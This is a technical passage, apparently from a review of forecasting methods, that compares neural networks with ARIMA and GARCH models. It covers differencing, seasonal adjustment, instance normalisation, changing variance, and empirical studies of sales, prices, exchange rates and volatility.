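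$$y_t = y_{t-1} + g(\Delta y_{t-1}, \dots, \Delta y_{t-p}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here Δ*y* is the change from one period to the next and *g* is an ordinary bounded network. The model is an integrated neural autoregression, the counterpart of an ARIMA model with *d* = 1. For a series that needs differencing twice, the first term becomes 2*y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂ and the inputs of *g* become second differences. An ARIMA model without moving-average terms is the special case in which *g* is linear.

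A forecaster who doesn't know how many times to difference the series can estimate the shortcut weights along with the others, then check the linear part for a unit root, just as for a linear autoregression. This works because the hidden units' contribution is bounded, so it can't offset the growth or decay of the linear part once the series is far from its usual level.

In *Stationary and Integrated Autoregressive Neural Network Processes*, Trapletti, Leisch and Hornik (2000) proved that for stationary networks, least-squares estimates of the weights are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the series gets longer. They also discussed tests for nonstationarity. The usual guarantees about estimation therefore depend on stationarity for networks as well. In practice, however, an estimated shortcut weight of 0.97 may come from a process with a true weight of 1, and weights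 of 0.97 and 1 give very different long-range forecasts.

### Why the last value is hard to beat

A short calculation shows why no method can beat the naive forecast on a random walk. Let *f* be any forecast of the next value based on the past, from any model, and let σ² be the variance of the shocks. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(y_{t+1} - f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (y_t - f)^2$$

The first term is the same for every method. The second is zero if the forecast equals the last value and positive otherwise, so any other forecast is worse on average, and a complicated model can at best learn to return its latest input. If the random walk has a constant drift, the best forecast is the last value plus the drift.

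Another method can still have a lower error in a particular test period by luck. Vaičiūnaitė first simulated a single random walk of 3,000 values and tested on the last 600. The support vector machine had an RMSE of 0.951, the recurrent network 0.953, the naive forecast (as ARIMA(0,1,0)) 0.954 and the feedforward network 0.983. The first two therefore beat the naive forecast, even though it is provably the best for a random walk. On 100 further random walks, the naive forecast had the lowest average error.

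Plots can also mislead by making forecasts look more accurate than they are. In Vaičiūnaitė's graphs, every model's forecasts follow the series closely but are shifted slightly to the right, because each forecast is close to the previous value. Share price forecasts often look impressive in print for the same reason.

### What differencing costs

Differencing a series that has no unit root discards useful information. In the φ model, where each value is φ times the last one plus a shock, a value far above the mean tends to be followed by a lower one. The naive forecast ignores this pull, and its expected squared error is

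$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{1+\varphi}$$

while the correct model has an expected squared error of σ². With φ = 0.99 the naive forecast is only 0.5 per cent worse. With φ = 0.95 it is 2.6 per cent worse, with φ = 0.5 it is 33 per cent worse, and with φ = 0, when the series is pure noise around a fixed mean, its squared error is twice as large as necessary.

A model that uses several past changes can recover part of the loss. For pure noise with a constant mean, the best forecast from *p* past changes has a squared error of σ²(1 + 1/(*p* + 1)), which is 50 per cent above σ² with one change, 20 per cent with four and 8 per cent with twelve. An ARIMA model can do the same with one moving-average coefficient close to −1, but a feedforward network needs the extra lags, and each lag adds weights to estimate.

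Vaičiūnaitė's simulations closely match the formula for the naive forecast. The table gives the average squared error over 100 series for each value of φ.

| φ | Feedforward network | Recurrent network | ARIMA(1,0,0), no differencing | ARIMA(0,1,0), the naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.33 | 70.39 | not fitted | 1.009 |
| 0.99 | 1.163 | 1.034 | 1.009 | 1.014 |
| 0.97 | 1.032 | 1.015 | 1.009 | 1.024 |
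| 0.95 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.009 | 1.034 |

All the networks received two past values of the raw series, rescaled but not differenced. They did far worse than the naive forecast on random walks but better than it at φ = 0.95. A researcher who compared a network only with ARIMA(0,1,0) would reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of the table, although nobody could reliably tell the series apart by eye. The correctly specified ARIMA model was the most accurate wherever Vaičiūnaitė fitted it.

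The huge averages in the first row come from some very bad runs. The feedforward network's squared error ranged from 0.98 on one random walk to 735 on another. Vaičiūnaitė attributed the failures to tuning the networks on a single series and reusing the settings for the rest. The distance the series travelled probably also contributed. With shocks of standard deviation 1, a stationary series with φ = 0.95 has a standard deviation of about 3 and hardly ever leaves the range of its previous 2,400 values. A random walk typically moves by about 24 over a test period of 600 steps, often to values outside the range the network was fitted on. A careful forecaster would have retuned the network or differenced the series, so the first row is weak evidence of what networks can achieve on random walks.

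Whether to difference a nearly nonstationary series also depends on its length. Vaičiūnaitė cites a study of series with 100 observations that recommended differencing whenever φ lies between 0.9 and 1, yet in the table above differencing made the linear model worse. Estimating a mean and a coefficient from *T* observations raises the squared error by very roughly 2/*T*, which is 2 per cent for 100 observations and less than 0.1 per cent for 2,400. At φ = 0.97, over-differencing raises it by 1.5 per cent. Assuming a unit root that isn't there therefore adds less error than estimating φ when the series is short, but more when it is long.

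### Trends around a line and trends that wander

Economists call a rising series trend-stationary if it has no unit root and deviates only temporarily from a fixed line. After a shock it returns to the line, so forecasts ten years ahead are about as accurate as forecasts for next year. In a difference-stationary series, such as a random walk with drift, shocks have permanent effects and forecast uncertainty keeps growing with the horizon. Subtracting a fitted line is the right treatment for the first kind and differencing for the second.

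A series with a unit root and one that is stationary around a trend can look almost identical in a sample of ordinary length, and unit root tests often fail to distinguish a root of 1 from one slightly below it. More than twenty years after Nelson and Plosser raised the question in 1982, economists were still arguing about which kind of series US national output was.

Qi and Zhang (2008), in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*, compared ways of handling trends when forecasting with neural networks. They simulated eight kinds of series, 100 of each, with 250 observations per series. Some had a deterministic trend and others a stochastic one. The trends could be straight or curved, or contain a break, and two further processes had autoregressive coefficients of 0.99 and 0.97. For each series they built a network in four ways, using past raw values, the date alone,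 deviations from a fitted straight line, or differences. They chose the network's size on a validation set of 25 observations, converted all forecasts back to the original scale, and tested the network on the last 25 observations.

For a straight fixed trend, subtracting the line was significantly better than differencing. This fits the calculation above, since differencing noise around a line creates the same problem as differencing noise around a mean. For a curved fixed trend, differencing was significantly better than everything else, probably because subtracting a straight line leaves the curve in the data. Differencing also had the lowest average error for every kind of wandering trend, including the two nearly nonstationary processes, but in most of those cases its lead over raw values and fitted lines was not statistically significant. Where the trend had a break, networks on raw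 values had errors almost 20 per cent larger than networks on data that had been differenced or had a fitted line subtracted. Using the date as the only input was the worst or second-worst choice throughout.

They then applied the four methods to the logarithm of real US gross national product, using 219 quarterly values from 1947 to 2001. Compared with forecasting from the raw values, differencing reduced the RMSE by 22 to 25 per cent and the mean absolute error by 10 to 21 per cent, depending on how much of the test period they counted. Subtracting a straight-line trend gave the worst forecasts.

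Qi and Zhang conclude that differencing is "always the best approach" whether or not a series has a unit root. Their own result for straight fixed trends doesn't fully support that claim, and they tested only one real series. But the advice is reasonable for economic data, where exactly straight trends are rare and unnecessary differencing usually does little harm. Their experiment included no ARIMA models, so it provides evidence about how to prepare data for a network but can't establish which kind of model is better.

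### Unit roots that vary

So far the unit root has been a fixed number. Swanson and Franses (1997), in *Nonlinear Econometric Modelling*, describe a model in which it varies randomly around 1:

$$y_t = a_t\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad a_t = e^{u_t}$$

The exponent *u*ₜ follows a stationary process, and in one version of the model *a*ₜ has a mean of 1. The series is mildly explosive in some periods and reverts towards zero in others.

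Differencing does not make such a series stationary, because the size of the change, (*a*ₜ − 1)*y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ, depends on the level of the series. If *a*ₜ has a standard deviation of 0.01, its variation adds movements of about 1 when the series is at 100 and about 10 when it is at 1,000. Taking logarithms helps if the series stays well above zero.

The average effect of a shock can also persist even when most shocks fade. In a simpler case, *a* is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the average effect of a shock never fades. But one rise and one fall together multiply the shock by 0.99, so after 100 periods with 50 of each, only 61 per cent of it is left. The average stays up because a few shocks grow very large.

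Swanson and Franses report a test whose null hypothesis is an ordinary fixed unit root. The test rejected this hypothesis in favour of a varying root for about half of a randomly selected group of macroeconomic series. It has little power in small samples. In one simulation with 250 observations, it detected a varying root only 15 per cent of the time, though still about three times as often as the standard unit-root test.

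Letting the root vary did not clearly improve forecasts. In forecasts one and four periods ahead, the model with a varying root had the lowest squared error about as often as a linear autoregression, a random walk or a linear model with gradually changing coefficients. It did relatively well for interest rates and prices, but linear models did better for unemployment. A network could in principle gain something if *u*ₜ is correlated over time, because recent growth rates then help predict the next one, and the best forecast is a nonlinear function of past values. If *u*ₜ is not correlated over time and *a*ₜ averages 1, the best forecast one step ahead is again the last value.

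### Removing the seasonal pattern first

The forecaster faces the same choice with seasonal data. They can estimate an index for each month, such as 1.2 for a December that is typically 20 per cent above the yearly average, then divide each value by its month's index, forecast the adjusted series and multiply each forecast by the index for its month. Another way to remove seasonality is seasonal differencing, as in the airline series.

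Hill and colleagues trained the networks in their successful 1996 study on deseasonalised data. To check how much this mattered, Nelson, Hill and colleagues (1999), in *Time series forecasting using neural networks*, trained a second set of networks on the 68 monthly series of the M-competition subset without the adjustment. On the seasonal series, the networks trained on deseasonalised data were significantly more accurate. Nelson and colleagues suggest that inconsistent handling of seasonality may explain the mixed results of earlier studies. It could account for some of the contrast between Hill's results and those of Patil, whose networks received past values without seasonal adjustment.

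In *Neural network forecasting for seasonal and trend time series*, Zhang and Qi (2005) tested neural networks on simulated and real series with both trend and seasonality, and compared them with seasonal ARIMA models. Networks trained on the raw data did not capture either pattern well. Removing either the trend or the seasonality first reduced the errors greatly, and removing both worked best.

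Their nine main real series were monthly US retail sales and industrial production figures, with between 120 and 660 observations. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, later reran the experiment on the same series and test period, the 12 months of 2001, and quoted the earlier errors next to their own. In the table, the first three columns of errors are Zhang and Qi's and the last two are Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's. All are RMSEs for forecasts one month ahead.

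| Series | Network on past values | Network after seasonal adjustment | ARIMA | Network on differences | Linear autoregression on differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 1,786 | 976 | 1,005 | 629 | 552 |
| Hardware | 105.1 | 49.2 | 100.7 | 35.7 | 25.8 |
| Clothing | 1,118 | 315 | 520 | 373 | 350 |
| Furniture | 227 | 99 | 124 | 173 | 180 |
| Bookstores | 170.5 | 88.7 | 98.2 | 91.5 | 111.2 |
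| Durable goods | 5.98 | 3.63 | 5.61 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Fuels | 1.83 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Consumer goods | 1.48 | 0.68 | 3.96 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Total production | 1.62 | 0.85 | 8.94 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

Zhang and Qi's neural network, trained on unadjusted past values, beat their ARIMA model on only two of the nine series. When they seasonally adjusted the data first, the network won on all nine. The underlying data, the ARIMA model and the test months were the same, so changing how the data were prepared was enough on its own to reverse the result.

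The choice of linear model matters almost as much. For total production, Zhang and Qi's ARIMA model had an error of 8.94, while Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's simpler linear autoregression had an error of 0.85. A network with an error of 1.07 is therefore far better than the ARIMA model but somewhat worse than the autoregression. When both received differenced data, the linear autoregression beat the average network on seven of nine series. The best of 30 random starts of the network beat it on eight, but a forecaster can't know beforehand which start that will be.

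They also compared differencing with subtracting a fitted straight line, averaging the errors for each method over 256 network sizes and 30 random starts. Differencing gave lower errors on eight of the nine series. For total production, the average error was 1.95 with differencing and 3.42 with a fitted line. The exception was clothing sales, where the average was 1,149 with differencing and 849 with a fitted line. Virili and Freisleben had already chosen differencing for their work on an economic series in 2000. According to Taskaya-Temizel and Casey, however, researchers had generally chosen one method or the other without comparing the two on test data.

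### Can a network learn the seasons?

The fourth column of errors in the table is evidence against Zhang and Qi's conclusion. The networks in that column were given first differences, which remove most of the trend but leave the seasonal pattern. In every row, their errors were lower than those of Zhang and Qi's network that used past values, by between 10 per cent (fuels) and 66 per cent (hardware).

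Taskaya-Temizel and Casey attribute this to the length of the input window. A network can easily reproduce a yearly pattern if its inputs include last year's value for the same month. For bookstore sales, errors were much larger with fewer than 12 months of input than with 12 or more. For total production, the best window in a wider search was 43 months, close to a 42-month cycle they found in the data. Two hidden units were enough for most series. Zhang and Qi gave their network selected lags of up to 36 months, so a short window can't have been its only problem. The differencing probably helped too.

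The comparison is limited because each test covers only 12 months, and Taskaya-Temizel and Casey seem to have picked the best of 256 network sizes by its error on those same months. Even so, Zhang and Qi's seasonally adjusted network had lower errors than Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's average network on six of the nine series. The experiment is good evidence that networks can learn a seasonal pattern, but weaker evidence that they should be given unadjusted data.

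Other researchers have argued on theoretical grounds that adjustment is unnecessary. Kourentzes and Crone cite Curry, who held that a network can model seasonality if its inputs reach back far enough, and that Zhang and Qi's results might reflect a poor choice of inputs. Crone and Dhawan supported this by modelling monthly patterns without adjustment, using enough lags. Zhang and Kline, however, found that deseasonalising quarterly series improved accuracy and that seasonal differencing worked best. Balkin and Ord called differencing unnecessary but didn't test what happened without it.

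Some of this conflict may come from treating all seasonal patterns alike. If December is always 20 per cent above average, a fixed index or an input that marks the month describes the pattern completely, and seasonal differencing over-differences the series. A fixed index goes out of date when the pattern drifts from year to year, and seasonal differencing is then the better choice. Kourentzes and Crone point out that the studies rarely reported which kind of seasonality their series had. For this reason, *Forecasting seasonal time series with multilayer perceptrons* (Crone and Kourentzes, 2009) concentrated on fixed seasonality and compared ways of presenting it to a network.

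The length of the series also matters. With ten years of monthly data, a network has only ten Decembers to learn from, so estimating twelve seasonal indices beforehand makes its task easier. Networks trained on thousands of related series can learn a common seasonal pattern from all of them.

### Normalisation inside the network

Forecasters who use large networks today seldom difference each series by hand. Most of these networks adjust the level themselves, one input window at a time. The best-known method is reversible instance normalisation, which Taesung Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022. For a window of *L* past values with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, it replaces each value *x* by

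$$\tilde{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The network works only with these rescaled values. Its output *z* then goes through the same steps in reverse:

$$\hat{y} = \sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}\;\frac{z-\beta}{\gamma} + \mu$$

The network learns the weights γ and β during training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all values in the window are equal.

The window 126, 127, 128, 129, 130 has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 the network receives −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The correct output is 2.12, which converts back to 128 + 2.12 × 1.41 ≈ 131. The window 26, 27, 28, 29, 30 produces the same inputs, and the same output converts back to 31. A network that has learned to continue a steady climb at one level can therefore continue it at any other, and the ceiling in the sales example no longer matters, even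 with bounded hidden units.

Subtracting the window's mean removes the same information as differencing, the overall level, because the *L* − 1 changes within a window determine how far each value lies from the mean, and vice versa. Both also increase the forecast error on a stationary series by the same amount. For pure noise around a fixed mean, the best forecast from the window is its average, with a squared error of σ²(1 + 1/*L*), which equals the earlier formula for *L* − 1 past changes. With a window of 100 values, this is 1 per cent above σ². Long windows have therefore made over-differencing a minor concern for these networks.

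Variants of the method are now standard in pretrained forecasting models, which are trained on a broad collection of series and then applied to new ones. Chronos-2, which Amazon released in October 2025, standardises each series and then applies a function similar to a logarithm to reduce the influence of extreme values. Toto, released by the software company Datadog the same year, updates the mean and standard deviation as it moves along the series, using only the values up to each point.

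Normalising the input window does not help with a shift that comes after the window. The reverse step uses the window's mean and standard deviation, so if the level jumps or the fluctuations double during the forecast period, the forecast will have the wrong level or scale. Two later methods try to predict the change. Dish-TS (Fan et al., 2023) estimates one level and scale for the input window and another for the forecast period. Liu et al. (2023) divide the series into short slices and forecast the mean and standard deviation of each future slice separately. Both methods can work only if the shift is predictable from the past, as with a trend or a recurring cycle.

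The method also removes information that is sometimes needed. Electricity demand that rises steadily from a low level may keep rising, but the same rise may have to stop if demand is already close to the grid's capacity. After normalisation the two windows are identical, so the network must forecast the same shape for both. In 2022 a different group led by Liu called this problem over-stationarisation and designed a network that normalises its inputs but passes the original mean and standard deviation to a later stage of the calculation.

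A third kind of shift leaves the mean and variance unchanged. Suppose φ changes from 0.8 to −0.8. With shocks of variance 1, the series has a variance of 2.8 before and after, so normalisation doesn't help. But values above the mean, which used to be followed by other high values, now tend to be followed by low ones. Forecasts that still use 0.8 have an average squared error of about 8, nearly three times that of forecasting the mean. A network can adapt only if its training data included both patterns and its window is long enough to tell them apart. An ARIMA model fitted before the change makes the same errors until someone re-estimates it.

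## Changing variance, noise and structural breaks

Some early comparisons suggested that ARIMA models suit calm series and neural networks suit volatile ones, but whether that is true depends on what makes the series volatile. Noise tends to hurt a network more than an ARIMA model. Changing variance can leave the best forecast unchanged, but it makes both models harder to fit. After a structural break, the forecaster's main task is to update the model quickly.

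### Noise

Suppose 99 per cent of the variance of a share's daily returns is unpredictable. Even a perfect model can then reduce the mean squared error by only 1 per cent compared with always forecasting the average return.

Estimation errors can easily cancel out such a small gain. As a rough rule, each coefficient estimated from *T* observations raises the squared error on new data by 1/*T* of the noise variance. With 1,000 days of data, the increase is 0.2 per cent for an autoregression with two coefficients and about 6 per cent, or six times the possible gain, for a fully fitted network with 61 weights. Stopping training early or penalising large weights reduces this increase.

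Contrary to the published comparisons, Zhao concluded that networks improve forecasts especially for short, noisy series. The evidence included a 1991 simulation by Marquez and colleagues, in which networks did best relative to regression models when noise was high and the sample small. Noise doesn't help a network learn, so the regressions probably suffered too. An analyst with few, noisy observations can hardly tell which form of regression is right.

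### Changing variance

Suppose each value in a series is 0.5 times the previous one plus a shock, and the latest value is 2. The best forecast of the next value is 1 in both calm and turbulent periods, but the margin of error differs. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent interval is 1 ± 1.96. If the standard deviation rises to 3, the interval widens to 1 ± 5.88. A model that assumes constant variance, fitted to equal amounts of calm and turbulent data, would give an interval of about 1 ± 4.4 in both periods.

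Changing variance does more damage when the model is fitted. If half the sample has shocks three times as large as the rest, that half supplies 90 per cent of the expected squared error, and least squares gives it correspondingly more influence. In the simplest case, estimating the mean of independent observations, discarding the more volatile half gives a more accurate estimate than using all the data.

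In the Box-Jenkins method, changing variance can lead the analyst to include lags that don't matter. The usual significance limits for autocorrelations assume constant variance and should wrongly flag any one lag 5 per cent of the time. In a long series of pure noise whose standard deviation triples halfway through, they wrongly flag lag 1 about 13 per cent of the time.

A flexible network can fit the turbulent half closely. A spare weight typically lowers the training error by about the variance of the noise it fits, which is 1 in the calm half and 9 in the turbulent half, so training tends to use spare weights on the turbulent months. Those months also have the most extreme inputs, so a hidden unit can easily respond to them alone.

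Tim Bollerslev introduced the GARCH model in 1986 as an extension of Robert Engle's ARCH model. In the most common version, GARCH(1,1), the variance of today's shock is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \varepsilon_{t-1}^2 + \beta_1 \sigma_{t-1}^2$$

Here ε is the shock, the part of the return that the model for the mean did not forecast. The coefficients must be positive, and α₁ + β₁ must be below 1. The variance then returns in the long run to α₀/(1 − α₁ − β₁).

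With α₀ = 0.02, α₁ = 0.08 and β₁ = 0.90, the long-run variance is 1. If a shock of 4 arrives when the variance is at that level, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 16 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.2. The expected excess over 1 then shrinks by 2 per cent a day, so half of it remains after about 34 days.

The usual way to estimate the coefficients is to maximise the likelihood, which for normal shocks means minimising

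$$\sum_t \left( \ln \sigma_t^2 + \frac{\varepsilon_t^2}{\sigma_t^2} \right)$$

A Gaussian likelihood with changing variance divides each squared error by the variance for that month, so turbulent months no longer dominate the fit. Maximizing this likelihood can jointly estimate an ARIMA model for the mean and a GARCH model for the variance. A network can use the same criterion if it has a second output for the variance, but nearly all the early comparisons used networks trained on plain squared error.

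Changing variance could in principle also make a network look better than it is. *On forecasting exchange rates using neural networks* (1998) tested this with simulated series and found that ignoring GARCH did not make networks spuriously successful. When the simulated series contained some other nonlinearity, the networks used it to improve their forecasts. On four real daily exchange rates against the Dutch guilder, the networks neither fitted nor forecast well, and the paper concludes that the nonlinearity often found in exchange rates is most likely GARCH. A test that detects nonlinearity in a series is therefore weak evidence that a network will forecast it better, because the nonlinearity may be only in the variance.

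### Retail sales in volatile and stable years

Alon, Qi and Sadowski (2001) address volatile and stable conditions most directly. They forecast total US retail sales with a neural network, an ARIMA model, Winters' exponential smoothing (which allows for trend and seasonality) and a regression, over two periods. The first, from 1978 to 1985, included several recessions followed by rapid growth, while the second, from 1986 to May 1995, had only one downturn. They found that the network did better than the traditional models. Cracan (2020), in *Retail sales forecasting using LSTM and ARIMA-LSTM*, repeated the comparison on both periods and added a much longer period and an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many time steps.

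The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors, averaged over forecasts one month ahead and forecasts of a whole year made at once.

| Method | 1978–1985 | 1986–1995 | 1967–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.21 | 1.80 | 1.83 |
| Winters' smoothing | 2.15 | 2.22 | 1.75 |
| Regression | 3.14 | 3.81 | 9.55 |
| Feedforward network | 1.73 | 2.94 | 3.99 |
| LSTM | 3.32 | 2.42 | 1.94 |

The feedforward network was the most accurate method in the volatile period and ARIMA in the stable one, which fits the common advice. But the LSTM, another neural network, was the worst method in the volatile period. Cracan also could not reproduce the original network's good results for 1986–1995.

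Volatility probably does not explain the feedforward network's win. The recessions came early in the first period and the test year was 1985, so the network was never tested on the turbulent years. Its inputs were only the month and a time trend, not past sales, so it could react to a shock only when Cracan refitted it. It probably won by fitting the trend better.

The ARIMA model it beat was also odd. Cracan fitted an ARIMA(12,2,11), which differences the series twice and has 23 coefficients, to seven years of monthly data. The usual model for such a series takes a seasonal difference and has only two or three coefficients.

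A test year has only twelve months, so chance plays a large part in the results. In the first period, ARIMA's error was 2.61 per cent when Cracan re-estimated the model every month and forecast one month ahead, but 1.81 per cent when Cracan forecast the whole year at once. Newer data should improve a forecast, so the 0.8-point increase in error shows how noisy these figures are. A Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether one method's squared errors are lower by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference between the feedforward network and ARIMA in either short period, but found the network significantly worse in the long period.

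Cracan did not include a naive forecast. The omission matters less for sales than for share prices, because a forecast that repeats last year's figure is easy to beat when sales grow by several per cent a year. A seasonal ARIMA model would have been a stronger benchmark.

### Turning points in farm prices

In 1996, Kohzadi and colleagues forecast monthly US cattle and wheat prices. According to Zhao, their neural networks were considerably more accurate than ARIMA models and captured more turning points, the months when a price switches between rising and falling.

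Turning points are a doubtful measure because the form of an ARIMA model can determine in advance how many it predicts. An ARIMA(1,1,0) model with a coefficient of 0.5 and no constant forecasts that the next change will be half the last one. The two always have the same sign, so the model can never predict a turning point, even if it is the best possible model for the series. With a coefficient of −0.5, it predicts one every month. The naive forecast predicts no change, so it can't be scored on this measure.

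The ranking of the models can also depend on the measure used. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2007), in *An investigation and comparison of artificial neural network and time series models*, forecast Chinese wheat prices with ARIMA, a neural network and a combination of the two. The combination had the smallest errors, but the neural network was best at predicting turning points and at making a profit.

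The lower average errors that Kohzadi and colleagues found are stronger evidence. But monthly farm prices often behave much like a random walk, so it matters whether the network also beat a forecast that repeats the last observed price. Zhao's summary compares the network only with ARIMA.

### Share prices and stock indices

A study's results can look very different depending on whether it forecasts prices or returns. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, the naive forecast, which repeats yesterday's price, has an average error of about 1.2 per cent. A network with a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 1.3 per cent on the same prices looks impressive but is less accurate than the naive forecast. *Comparison of ARIMA and Artificial Neural Networks Models for Stock Price Prediction* (Adebiyi, Adewumi and Ayo, 2014) reported that a network outperformed ARIMA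 on data from the New York Stock Exchange. Beating ARIMA on prices is informative only if the ARIMA model was at least as accurate as the naive forecast.

Kumar (2009), in *Nonlinear Prediction of the Standard & Poor's 500 and the Hang Seng*, avoided this problem by forecasting daily returns. The data were also unusually long, with about 20,000 trading days for the US index and 8,400 for the Hong Kong one. By the rough rule above, the network for the US index, with three inputs and four hidden units, lost only about 0.1 per cent to estimation error. Kumar tested both methods on each of the 36 months from 2006 to 2008, re-estimating them every month on all earlier data, and measured how often they got the direction of the market right. The yearly averages, in per cent, are:

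| Year | S&P 500, network | S&P 500, ARIMA | Hang Seng, network | Hang Seng, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 |
| 2007 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 58.6 | 53.5 |
| 2008 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 48.1 |

The networks were ahead in all three years, but volatility probably did not produce their advantage. Their lead was not largest in 2008, the year of the financial crisis and by far the most turbulent of the three, and their accuracy was lowest that year. They also stayed ahead after Kumar filtered the changing variance out of the returns.

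There are reasons to doubt the size of the advantage. For normally distributed returns, a forecast whose correlation with the actual return is ρ gets the sign right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The networks' average success rate over the three years, 56 to 57 per cent, implies a correlation of about 0.2 between forecasts and returns. The forecasts would then explain 3 to 5 per cent of the variance of daily returns, which is a lot for two heavily traded indices. Kumar does not report squared errors that would confirm this. Kumar also describes no validation data separate from the 36 test months, so he may have chosen the number of hidden units partly by test performance.

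The ARIMA benchmark also looks faulty. It predicted the direction of the S&P 500 correctly on only 18 per cent of days in December 2008 and 22 per cent in October 2007, and random guessing would rarely do so badly. One possible cause is that the models Kumar selected, ARIMA(2,1,2) and ARIMA(1,1,1), differenced returns that were already differences of log prices.

Always predicting that the market will rise is a simple baseline for forecasts of direction, and it is right slightly more than half the time over long periods. Kumar did not include this baseline. Kumar also reported higher trading profits for the networks but did not say whether those profits allowed for trading costs.

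Ranking models by profit can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. Pilerot and Waldenbäck Hellman (2017), in *Comparing forecasts of ARMAs and ANNs on OMXS30*, compared six linear models with three neural networks on the main Swedish share index. The model that performed worst on statistical measures was among the best when they used its forecasts to trade. They also included a forecast of zero return, which is the right naive forecast for returns. Overall, they found that neither the linear models nor the networks were better.

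### Exchange rates

Studies of exchange rates more often included the random walk for comparison. Kuan and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates Using Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, forecast daily changes in the logarithms of five currencies' exchange rates against the US dollar between 1980 and 1985. For each currency they tried 30 feedforward and 30 recurrent networks. They selected the best three of each kind by scoring predictions that each used only earlier data, so the test period did not affect the choice. They tested these networks on the last 50, 100 and 150 days.

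None of the selected networks had a significantly lower squared error than the random walk. However, many of them predicted the direction of change correctly about 60 per cent of the time for every currency except the Canadian dollar, which is significantly better than chance. Most of the ARMA models tested (ARIMA models without differencing, since the data were already changes) were right about half the time.

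These two results are hard to reconcile. By the formula above, a success rate of 60 per cent should reduce the squared error by 9 to 10 per cent. For the British pound, the selected networks initially had errors 5 to 8 per cent below the random walk's over the last 50 days. Over the last 150 days, their errors ranged from 3 per cent below the random walk's to 3 per cent above.

The networks may have been right mainly about the direction of small movements, which contribute little to squared error. They may also have benefited from a trend. The dollar rose strongly in the second half of 1984, when most of the test days fell, so always predicting a stronger dollar would probably also have been right more than half the time. The three test periods overlap, so their results are not independent.

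The finding of no significant difference is weak evidence because the test could hardly detect differences. One recurrent network for the German mark had a mean squared error of 2.09, compared with 0.61 for the random walk, and even this gap was not significant.

The abstract of the published version, Kuan and Liu's *Forecasting exchange rates using feedforward and recurrent neural networks* (1995), is more favourable to networks. It reports that for certain currencies some networks had significantly lower squared errors than the random walk, a significant ability to predict direction, or both. Brooks's *Predicting stock index volatility* (1998) went further, summarising what appears to be the same study as showing that networks generally did significantly better than ARMA models. Kuan and Liu's work can therefore be cited for or against networks.

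Hann and Steurer (1996) compared networks with linear models for the dollar–mark rate in *Much ado about nothing*. According to Zhao, the networks did better on weekly data and about equally well on monthly data. One of their measures was Theil's U, which usually divides a model's error by that of the naive forecast. Weekly data provide about four times as many observations as monthly data, which helps a network, and a nonlinear pattern that lasts a week or two may disappear in monthly figures.

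Other evidence against a random walk is stronger. Zhao cites a 1999 study by Hu and colleagues in which networks beat the random walk on the weekly pound–dollar rate at short horizons, and a 2000 study by Leung and colleagues in which networks beat it significantly on monthly rates. *Neural network forecasting of the British pound/US dollar exchange rate* also reports an advantage over linear models, mainly at short horizons. The guilder study and the exchange-rate series in the Santa Fe competition instead support the random walk. Together, these results suggest that any predictable pattern in exchange rates is small and varies between currencies and periods. They do not link the networks' successes to the more volatile currencies.

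### Forecasting volatility itself

Traders and risk managers often need to know how large price movements will be, whatever their direction. An ARIMA model of prices is a weak benchmark for this task because it treats the variance as constant. A fair comparison tests a neural network against GARCH or a linear model of measured volatility.

The true variance on a given day is unobservable, so early studies used the squared daily return, which is a very noisy measure of it. In the GARCH example above, even a forecast made with the true coefficients would explain only 14 per cent of the variation in squared returns. A linear forecast based on yesterday's squared return alone would explain 4 per cent, because it leaves out the earlier returns that GARCH includes through the β₁ term.

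Brooks compared a neural network with GARCH models, autoregressions, moving averages and a random walk in forecasting the daily volatility of the New York stock market. He fitted each model to the latest 2,000 days, forecast the next day's volatility and then moved the window forward one day, producing 431 forecasts. The network had eight hidden units, but the only past volatility it used as an input was the previous day's. Brooks called its performance reasonable but hardly worth the extra effort. Because the network had so little information about the past, this result can't show how well a better-designed one might do.

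The test period included the crash of October 1987, which accounted for almost all the variation the models had to explain. A 20 per cent fall has a squared return 400 times that of a 1 per cent fall, and the mean squared error then squares the errors in forecasting those squared returns. When Brooks left out the data from October 1987 onwards, every model's errors fell by at least half. EGARCH, a version of GARCH in which price falls can raise volatility more than equal rises, went from one of the poorer models to one of the best. The result of a comparison that includes one crash may therefore depend almost entirely on each model's errors on a few days.

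Later studies of this kind remained divided. Arnerić, Poklepović and Aljinović (2014), in *GARCH based artificial neural networks in forecasting conditional variance of stock returns*, designed a recurrent network as a nonlinear counterpart of GARCH. This is possible because GARCH(1,1) can be rewritten as an ARMA model of the squared shocks:

$$\varepsilon_t^2 = \alpha_0 + (\alpha_1+\beta_1)\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2 - \beta_1 v_{t-1} + v_t$$

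Here *v* is the difference between the squared shock and its forecast variance. The network received the last squared shock and its own last error and passed them through a single hidden unit. It forecast better than GARCH(1,1) on 252 days of Croatian share returns.

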